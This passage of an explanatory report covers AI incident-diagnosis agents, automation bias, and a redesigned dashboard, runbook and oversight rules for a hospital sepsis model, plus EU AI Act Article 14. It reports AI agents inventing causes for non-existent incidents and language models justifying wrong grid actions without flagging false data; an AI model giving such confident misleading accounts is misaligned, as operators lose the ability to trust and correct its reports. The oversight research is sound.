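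The choice of model also matters. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models that a company could run on its own computers. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine diagnosis agents, all running on the same model, then tried one of them with a stronger model.

| Test | What counted as correct | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
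| Riddell and colleagues, 300 faults | First component named | Best 36% on one system, 11% on a larger one |
| Artificial Analysis and IBM, 59 incidents | Every cause, with a penalty for extra ones | Best 47% in May 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis, same test | As above | Best 56.2% in late November 2026 |
| Fang and colleagues, 500 failures | Exact set of causes | 20.7% on average |
| Lu and colleagues, 500 failures | The one service named | 43% to 80% with Qwen 3.5 Plus, 90% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
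| Bi and colleagues, 90 failures | First component named | Best 88.9%, with GPT-6.1 Sol |

Bi and colleagues compared the tools with one another and with statistical methods, but not with engineers. Random guessing would have scored 5.5%. Scores above 88.9% may be possible, because the team could not afford to test Anthropic's strongest models.

Their cases were also easier than some real incidents. They told each tool when the incident took place, and they removed nearly all cases with more than one fault. They would have excluded the invented hospital's morning, because the slow servers and the lactate values were separate faults. They also removed failures that left no visible evidence in the data, so the scores don't show much about how well the tools diagnose silent failures.

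A tool that presupposes an incident may also report one that never happened. Causely, which sells diagnosis software, reports in *Causely* (2026) that it asked OpenAI's Codex agent for the cause of a non-existent incident, and Codex blamed a program restart from 74 minutes earlier. Causely's product can return "no active root cause", which the reactor classifier cannot do.

Running a tool again exposes some of its mistakes. Bi and colleagues ran their two investigating agents three times. With GPT-6 Luna, in about a third of cases, the agents solved the case in some runs but not in others. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, this happened in only 7% to 8% of cases. By a rough calculation from their figures, most of Sol's wrong answers were in cases that it got wrong all three times, so an engineer who got a wrong answer and asked again would usually have got another.

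### Mistakes that people also make

Lu and colleagues read 154 failed investigations by one agent to see what had gone wrong. The agent trusted the loudest anomaly too much in 42% of the failures with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33% of those with Qwen 3.5 Plus. It treated silence or missing data as a sign of health in 30% of the failures with Claude and 44% with Qwen. It kept an early hypothesis despite later evidence against it in 28% with Claude and 35% with Qwen. These percentages overlap because one investigation could go wrong in several ways.

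The same team then added checks to six agents. Before investigating, each agent got a list of common mistakes to avoid and a summary of the available data. Before answering, it had to reconcile its conclusion with the evidence it had collected. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and test, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The agent with the largest gain had started at 3.5% accuracy.

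The checks helped agents collect evidence, but agents misinterpreted measurements about as often as before. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites an earlier study of five models in which weaker and stronger models had the same main types of failure, and better instructions alone did not remove them.

Longer investigations by AI agents are not necessarily better. The agents that Lu and colleagues could compare took more steps when they were wrong than when they were right. In the ITBench-AA results from May, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. An operator may mistake a long list of completed checks for thoroughness when the tool was getting no closer to the cause.

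### What people do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without looking for evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine has not flagged. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

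*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without an AI tool. In 477 of 5,264 readings (9.1%), a pathologist who had been wrong without the tool was right with it. That is a large number of corrections, though some might have happened on a second reading even without the tool.

The tool was wrong in 120 readings, and in 93 of these (77.5%) the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its mistake. That percentage overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the tool. In the other 12, the pathologist changed from right to wrong. Those 12 are 10% of the 120 readings, but this understates the problem, because the tool could mislead only pathologists who would otherwise have been right. There were at most 39 such readings, so bad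 advice overturned a correct diagnosis in about three in ten of them, or more.

In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI advice introduced more mistakes than it corrected. Experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their judgement to match the AI's only 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. Time pressure made the new mistakes larger but not more common.

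Such results depend heavily on the tool's accuracy. Suppose an engineer working alone would find the right cause in 70% of incidents, a tool is right in 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the engineer accepts the tool's answer in half of their disagreements, the tool corrects about 128 wrong diagnoses in every 1,000 incidents and replaces about 53 correct ones with wrong ones. If the tool is right only half the time, it corrects 75 and introduces 175 errors. An engineer who defers equally often whether the tool is right or wrong benefits only if the tool is more accurate than the engineer. To benefit from a less accurate tool, the engineer has to recognise at least some of its mistakes.

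Studies of engineers have been much smaller. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a diagnosis tool tried by six on-call engineers at one company, who verified each command it proposed before running it. This guards against harmful commands but, like the cross-check between two pilots, it can miss a wrong diagnosis. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026), an AI agent worked on every incident for eight weeks, and eight engineers reviewed the changes it proposed to the team's runbooks. If a reviewer accepted a wrong diagnosis, the runbook could mislead people on later shifts who had never seen the original incident. Groups of six and eight are too small to show how often engineers accept wrong diagnoses.

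### Explanations, confidence figures and ranked causes

An explanation might help an operator catch a mistake, but it can also make the mistake more convincing. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) examines explanations written for the operators of an electricity grid. An AI agent estimated demand from German data and adjusted generation, and a language model explained each adjustment in a sentence.

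The researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten hourly steps, which shifted the agent's estimate by as much as 490 megawatts. Three models each wrote ten explanations during this period, and none of the 30 mentioned that the data might be wrong. GPT-4o described one adjustment as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick", which matched the false reading. Similarly, a model could accurately explain that a patient in the invented hospital had a low sepsis score because of a low lactate value, even if that value was wrong.

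In a second test, the agent had adjusted generation in the wrong direction, although its own planning method rated an opposite adjustment higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of 20 such actions, and Gemini justified 19 of 20. The instructions encouraged this, because the model had to explain why the agent had chosen the action and leave out the mathematics. The false readings were also hard to spot, because the shift was less than 1% of the grid's capacity and the agent's ordinary error was about 400 megawatts. Raval and colleagues did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have detected the shift.

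These studies tested the texts, not operators. Their results show that a fluent explanation can accompany a wrong belief or action, but a separate experiment is needed to find out how many operators it would fool. The models are also a few generations old.

Explanations are more useful when they point to something an operator can check. In the online shop, one tool cited a log message about refused connections that had appeared 43 times before the failure and 609 times during it. An engineer could confirm that in seconds. But a diagnosis can be right even when its explanation is flawed. Fang and colleagues found that models named a faulty service in 76.0% of cases but traced a verified path from such a service to the symptom in only 61.5%. An engineer who rejected every diagnosis without such a path would discard about a fifth of these partly or wholly correct diagnoses.

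A list of several possible causes is more likely to include the right one. On the larger system that Riddell and colleagues tested, one small model named the right component first in 11% of cases and in its top three in 33%. Random guessing would have improved only from 2% to 5%. On the smaller system, the best score rose from 36% to 52%, but guessing would have risen from 10% to 30%, so much of that gain may have come from having more guesses. The engineer still has to work out which of the three is right.

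Confidence figures can mislead even when they are accurate. Suppose a tool gives the hospital engineer a 90% probability that the servers are overloaded, and it is right nine times out of ten when it gives that figure. If the only other possible cause is a corrupt laboratory feed, the probability of that is 10%, far above the roughly 2% at which withdrawing the model became the better choice. The engineer needs to see the probability of the most dangerous alternative as well as that of the most likely cause. *JustDiag!* (2026) proposes a tool that shows evidence, alternatives and uncertainty together, but warns that people who trust it too much could still spread a wrong diagnosis.

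### A faster diagnosis or a more persuasive mistake

The best argument for these tools is that they can look where an operator has no reason to. In the online shop, Codex's third command ran a program it had written to compare every measurement for every component before and during the failure. A similar comparison in the invented hospital could have found the ninefold fall in lactate, if the tool had access to the laboratory data as well as the servers. It would also have been quick. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the agent that wrote database queries averaged 45 seconds per case and was right in 85.6% of cases.

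Speed has a drawback, because an answer that arrives in 45 seconds may reach the engineer before they have formed their own view, as the family physician's wrong diagnosis reached the students in the Basel trial. An AI tool's diagnosis might influence the engineer less than a physician's influenced the students, or more. Writing down a first guess before seeing the tool's answer at least makes any disagreement visible.

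Agreement between an operator and an AI tool is weaker evidence of a correct diagnosis than it seems, because people and tools tend to go wrong on the same cases. In the lung trial, pathologists working without the tool were wrong in at most 18% of all readings, but in at least 68% of readings of cases the tool got wrong. Similarly, a failure that makes cart look like the cause to an engineer can easily mislead a language model in the same way.

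## What should a dashboard and its response procedures for an AI system contain?

An engineer needs at least one piece of evidence from outside the monitored system, because people and AI tools tend to misdiagnose the same failures. In the invented hospital, nothing on the engineer's dashboard gave a reason to check the laboratory results. A better dashboard and runbook could give one. Much of their design has to be based on inference, because researchers have seldom tested how people use monitoring alerts for AI.

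### Research on monitoring alerts for AI

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies and finds that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to whether engineers can use the alerts they get, for example to tell which component is at fault. The two people who screened the full papers often disagreed at first about which to include, so another team might have reviewed a somewhat different set.

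After an alert, engineers have to reconstruct the state of the system to tell whether the cause was a harmless change in the world, bad data or misuse of the model, according to *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025). They often lack the records to do it. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, e-commerce and other industries. Six groups mentioned statistics about a model's predictions, four mentioned real-world outcomes, and only one mentioned the age of stored data. Some teams may have recorded things that nobody mentioned, and no group came from a hospital.

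Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources, from academic papers to vendors' websites. They divided an AI system into five layers: data preparation, the model, any agents built on it, the servers, and the application with its effects on the organisation. No source monitored all five, and only eight monitored four. Not every system needs all five monitored, because only some have agents, and the hospital's does not. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 reported no formal evaluation, nine evaluated it in live use and two ran a user study.

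### A redesigned screen

In the redesigned hospital, the laboratory changes its units at 06:00 on Monday, the backup job starts at 08:40 and the "slow response" alert arrives at 08:50. In the table, "inferred" means that the recommendation is based on incidents or reasoning and has not been tested directly.

| Part of the screen | Before | After | Evidence for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
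| Top line | "Slow response: 9 seconds" | "Servers: slow. Outputs: last confirmed Sunday 20:00" | Inferred |
| Recent changes | Software releases only, on another page | New laboratory units and backup job, on the same time axis as the alert | Inferred |
| Signs that the leading diagnosis does not explain | None | "Not explained by overload: median lactate fell from 14 to 1.6" | Tested elsewhere, in part |
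| Age and source of each measurement | "Lactate 4" | "Lactate 4, 25 minutes old. Laboratory's unit: mmol/L. Model's unit: mg/dL" | Inferred |
| Independent check | None | Ten latest lactate results, compared with the laboratory's own record | In use on medical AI, effect on diagnosis untested |
| Layout | Every chart at once | Summary first, with charts and logs behind it | Tested on faulty AI agents, not on live alerts |

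The top line keeps the slow-response alert and shows the state of the outputs beside it. It uses the label "last confirmed" because no chart can prove that the scores are right. The number of high scores is only weak evidence either way. Suppose 20 of the hospital's 400 patients normally have high scores, and on Monday the number drops to 13. If patients' scores were independent, chance alone would produce a count that low about one hour in 15. Comparing ten lactate results with the laboratory's record is a much better check, because it shows directly whether the units match.

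The comparison has to get the laboratory's record by a different route from the model's own feed, or both sides will contain the same error. A test that uses an imaginary patient also has to start in the laboratory's system. For example, an engineer might send the model an imaginary patient with a lactate of 36 every hour and confirm that the score is high. If that result enters after the laboratory feed, the test will keep passing even when a fault in the feed gives real patients the wrong scores.

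Radiology already has a similar check. Nirujan and colleagues describe a registry, ACR Assess-AI, in which a language model extracts a diagnosis from each radiologist's written report and a program compares it with the imaging AI's finding. Staff can then examine any disagreements. The extracted diagnosis may be wrong, and the report is not a fully independent check if the radiologist saw the AI's finding before writing it.

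Patients' later outcomes are harder to use. As Nirujan and colleagues note, treatment prompted by a high score may prevent the event that would have confirmed the score. A low score followed by sepsis is much clearer evidence of a mistake, but it comes too late to help that patient.

Showing recent changes beside the alert could mislead the engineer. The backup job started ten minutes before the alert and the laboratory changed its units almost three hours before, so the more recent change would reinforce the wrong diagnosis. The time axis should therefore go back at least to the last time anyone confirmed the outputs. It should also include changes made outside the software team, because the engineer would not otherwise know that the laboratory had changed its units. In a service that changes as often as Cloudflare's, the dashboard would have to show changes to the affected inputs first.

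Engineers write down in advance what each common fault can do, so that the software can list any signs the suspected fault doesn't explain. Overload can make results late or missing, but it can't divide lactate values by nine, so the software lists the drop in lactate separately. The reactor program that found a second leak used this principle. Lu and colleagues' AI agents became more accurate when they used a set of checks, one of which was to reconcile their answer with the evidence. Neither test shows that a list on a screen changes an engineer's mind. The list will also include some harmless oddities whenever the engineers' account of a fault is incomplete.

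The dashboard must show the unit the laboratory sent. If the software printed the unit it assumed, the engineer would see "4 mg/dL", which looks like a healthy patient's result. Better still, the software could reject any result with an unexpected unit. A limit on the number would not catch the error, because 4 is a possible value in either unit.

All this information could easily crowd the screen. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested one remedy with 12 developers who were diagnosing a faulty system of cooperating AI agents. The tool showed the overall plan first, then the actions within it, and the detailed logs only on request. The developers found more potential errors with it than with the logs alone, and reported a lower workload. But they knew that the system was faulty, whereas an on-call engineer has to decide whether there is a second fault at all. People can also raise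 a count of potential errors by suspecting too much.

### A runbook for any alert about the model

The old runbooks required the engineer to choose between "slow responses" and "suspect outputs" before doing anything. The new runbook can be started from any alert about the model, just as symptom-based procedures start from a measured condition.

1. At once, put a notice on the score screen: "A low score does not rule out sepsis." Call the duty clinical lead.
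2. Within five minutes, ask the laboratory to read out its ten latest lactate results, with their units and times. Compare them with what the model received.
3. Choose a branch.
   - If any result or unit differs, if the number of high scores is outside its usual range, or if the laboratory cannot answer in time, withdraw the model and start bedside screening. Then restart the servers if they are still slow.
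   - If all ten match and the scores look normal, restart the servers and remove the notice.
4. Check a named measurement at a set time. Ten minutes after a restart, answers should take less than two seconds and the number of high scores should still be in its usual range. One hour after someone corrects the feed, ten new lactate results should match. If not, stop and return to step 2 with a colleague who has not heard the current diagnosis.
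5. Close the incident only when response time is normal and ten new lactate results match the laboratory's record.

Step 4 should use a measurement that would stay bad if the diagnosis were wrong. Response time is not enough on its own because it can improve even when the diagnosis is wrong, as the original story showed.

In the invented Monday example, the laboratory reads out "4 millimoles per litre" at 08:55, and the engineer sees that the model has recorded 4 milligrams per decilitre. The clinical lead withdraws the model two minutes later. The servers stay slow slightly longer than under the old runbook, but nobody keeps trusting the low scores.

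The runbook does not help between 06:00 and 08:50, because staff open it only after an alert. If the backup job had run on Tuesday, no alert would have sounded on Monday and nobody would have opened the runbook. The hospital should therefore make the laboratory comparison on a schedule as well as after alerts. An hourly comparison would have revealed the new units by about 07:00, before the servers slowed down.

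None of these steps has been tested directly in AI monitoring. Limiting harm before finding the cause is established practice in nuclear plants and cockpits, and Cloudflare's engineers reduced errors that way, but its value in this hospital is inferred. The value of the timed re-diagnosis is also inferred, as is that of the laboratory check, which rests on the earlier calculation of costs. In the German simulations, written steps improved treatment once a team had the right diagnosis, so the instructions within each branch have been tested, though not in AI monitoring. The Basel trial did not test the remedy in step 4, which is to consult a colleague who has not heard the current diagnosis.

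### Who may withdraw the model, and what replaces it

According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseeing a running AI system requires expert judgement, so the job usually goes to experts in the subject or to people trained to detect AI failures. An overseer may also pass the intervention to someone else. The hospital's engineer can read a server chart but cannot judge whether a lactate value makes sense for a patient, so the engineer needs to be able to reach a clinician by phone.

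Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and warn against giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. They also offer a template for recording who does what. When they filled it in for an AI hiring system, they found that two named overseers might each leave the decision to the other. They have applied the template to four cases as a planning exercise, but have not measured whether it improves interventions.

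The hospital could settle the matter with four rules:

- The engineer on call may put up the notice without asking anyone.
- The duty clinical lead, one named person on each shift, may withdraw the model.
- If the clinical lead does not answer within five minutes, the engineer may withdraw it and must tell the senior nurse on duty.
- Only the clinical lead may bring the model back.

These inferred rules make it easier to withdraw the model than to restore it, because withdrawing it needlessly does much less harm than trusting corrupt scores. They still depend on having staff to replace the model.

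An older version of the model would not work as a replacement, because it would use the same laboratory feed. Multiplying every lactate value by nine would correct the new results but make the ones stored before 06:00 wrong. Nurses would have to screen patients at the bedside using pulse, breathing, temperature and blood pressure, which do not come from the laboratory.

At six minutes a patient, screening all 400 patients once would take 40 nurse-hours. If 60 patients have had a lactate result since 06:00, screening those 60 first would take six nurse-hours, or half an hour for 12 nurses. The model could meanwhile keep scoring patients with no new lactate result. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a committee similarly limits the AI to certain groups of patients. A partial withdrawal saves a lot of work, but it is safe only if lactate is the only thing wrong. The hospital should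 probably begin with a full withdrawal and narrow it once the laboratory has confirmed that the other inputs are correct.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will eventually require some of this. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include systems for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and some AI in regulated products. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

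- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last of these, stopping in a safe state, is harder than it looks for a system that gives warnings. If the sepsis model stops and nobody tells the nurses, they could take the absence of alerts to mean that their patients are well. A safe state for this model therefore has to include the nurses' screening round. The article does not tell providers how to design alerts or runbooks, but a screen that showed only server speed would be unlikely to enable anyone to detect unexpected performance in the scores.

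Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, shows no change to its wording. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, along with most other duties for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note for businesses, says that these products include medical devices and that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

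The sepsis model would probably count as a medical device, so the relevant date would be August 2028. If the same type and model is already on the market by then, the Act will cover it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amending law also lets the Commission limit some requirements where product law already gives equal protection, so the duties for medical AI may still change.

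### What the redesign costs

Withdrawing the model whenever the laboratory fails to answer will cause some needless withdrawals. In the earlier invented figures, 95 of every 100 slow-response alerts came from overload alone. If the laboratory misses one call in ten, the hospital will withdraw a sound model nine or ten times in those 100 alerts, causing about 19 units of harm. Restarting without checking would cause 500 units. The difference would shrink if the laboratory often failed to answer or if corrupt feeds were much rarer.

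In 19 cases out of 20, the notice to nurses will cast doubt on good scores, and nurses may learn to ignore it. Removing the notice as soon as the check passes should help, though nobody knows by how much.

Ordinary repairs will also take longer. Five extra minutes for each of the 95 overloads adds up to almost eight hours per 100 alerts. The delay matters little for a model that scores patients once an hour but could matter a lot for one that approves card payments. A team that needs faster repairs could restart the servers and make the comparison at the same time, as long as nobody can close the incident until the comparison passes.

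More checks also mean more alerts. An hourly check with a 1% false alarm rate produces about seven false alerts in 30 days, and six such checks produce about 43. In a survey of 91 practitioners, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), respondents already reported extra work, alert fatigue and difficulty setting alert thresholds. Naveed and colleagues list combining alerts from a single failure as an unsolved problem. The hospital could call an engineer at night only when the laboratory comparison fails, since that check should rarely fail without a reason, and leave the statistical signs on the dashboard. That would reduce false alerts, but faults in inputs other than lactate might go unnoticed until morning.

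Monitoring does not have to slow the model down. Nirujan and colleagues describe a phishing detector that identified drift within 18 seconds while answering in about 50 milliseconds, at 2,300 requests a second. Designers can avoid a slowdown by running monitors separately from the part that makes predictions. If the hospital ran its new checks on the same servers as the model, the checks could overload those servers, as the backup job did.

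Somebody also has to build and maintain the dashboard. Leest and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of respondents had no monitoring tools or only ones they had built themselves. In Naveed and colleagues' review, 30 sources reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills, almost as many as the 31 that reported trouble locating the cause of a fault. A list of recent changes becomes less useful when the laboratory doesn't record them consistently.

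### Testing the design with a hidden fault

A useful test would show engineers an alert about a minor fault while a more serious fault was under way, without telling them that there were two faults. It should run on a copy of the system with recorded data, so that it can't affect real patients. Some sessions should contain only the minor fault, because otherwise engineers could do well by withdrawing the model every time.

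| Alert the engineer sees | Hidden fault | Correct first procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow responses | Laboratory has changed its units | Withdraw the model |
| Slow responses | None | Restart the servers |
| Disk nearly full | Laboratory results reach the model 12 hours late | Withdraw the model |
| Disk nearly full | None | Free some space |

Another session should break the independent check itself, for example by freezing it on its last successful result. An engineer might then trust "ten of ten match" without noticing that the comparison was last run on Sunday. Gaube and colleagues include delayed data among the ways oversight tools can fail.

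*DDB* (2026), a study of a debugging tool for ordinary software that runs on several machines, offers a partial model. Participants had 20 minutes to find and fix known bugs. With the new tool, they found the cause in every trial and fixed 89% of the bugs in time, while most attempts to find the cause with the older tools failed. The researchers recorded success, time to find the cause and time to fix it. These measure a search well, but they do not show how long someone spent repairing the wrong thing or what damage that did.

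A test for misleading alerts needs three others.

The researchers must decide before the test begins which procedures count as a correct first response. For example, they would have to decide whether to mark an engineer correct for restarting the servers and then immediately checking the feed.

The time to abandon a wrong procedure runs from its first step until the engineer stops and looks for another cause. Some engineers will never stop, so the results should include the share still following the wrong procedure when the session ends, because an average that left them out would make the worst design look better than it was. The session also has to be long enough to avoid the cut-off problem in the South African trial.

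The researchers could measure harm in the meantime by multiplying the number of patients with falsely low scores by how long staff rely on those scores. For example, twelve such patients over 50 minutes come to ten patient-hours. The researchers should report needless withdrawals separately, because a design could reduce this harm by causing many of them.

Randomly assigning engineers to the old or new screen, and separately to the old or new runbook, would show which change helped. If one change raised the share of engineers whose first procedure was correct from 30% to 60%, a test with about 84 engineers, half with the change and half without, would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The same 84 engineers would be enough for both comparisons if the effect of the screen did not depend much on the runbook.

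Few hospitals have 84 on-call engineers, so several would have to take part. Giving each engineer many sessions would reduce the number of engineers needed, but anyone who has just missed a hidden fault will look for one next time. Each engineer's first session is therefore the most realistic, and the researchers should analyse it separately from the rest.
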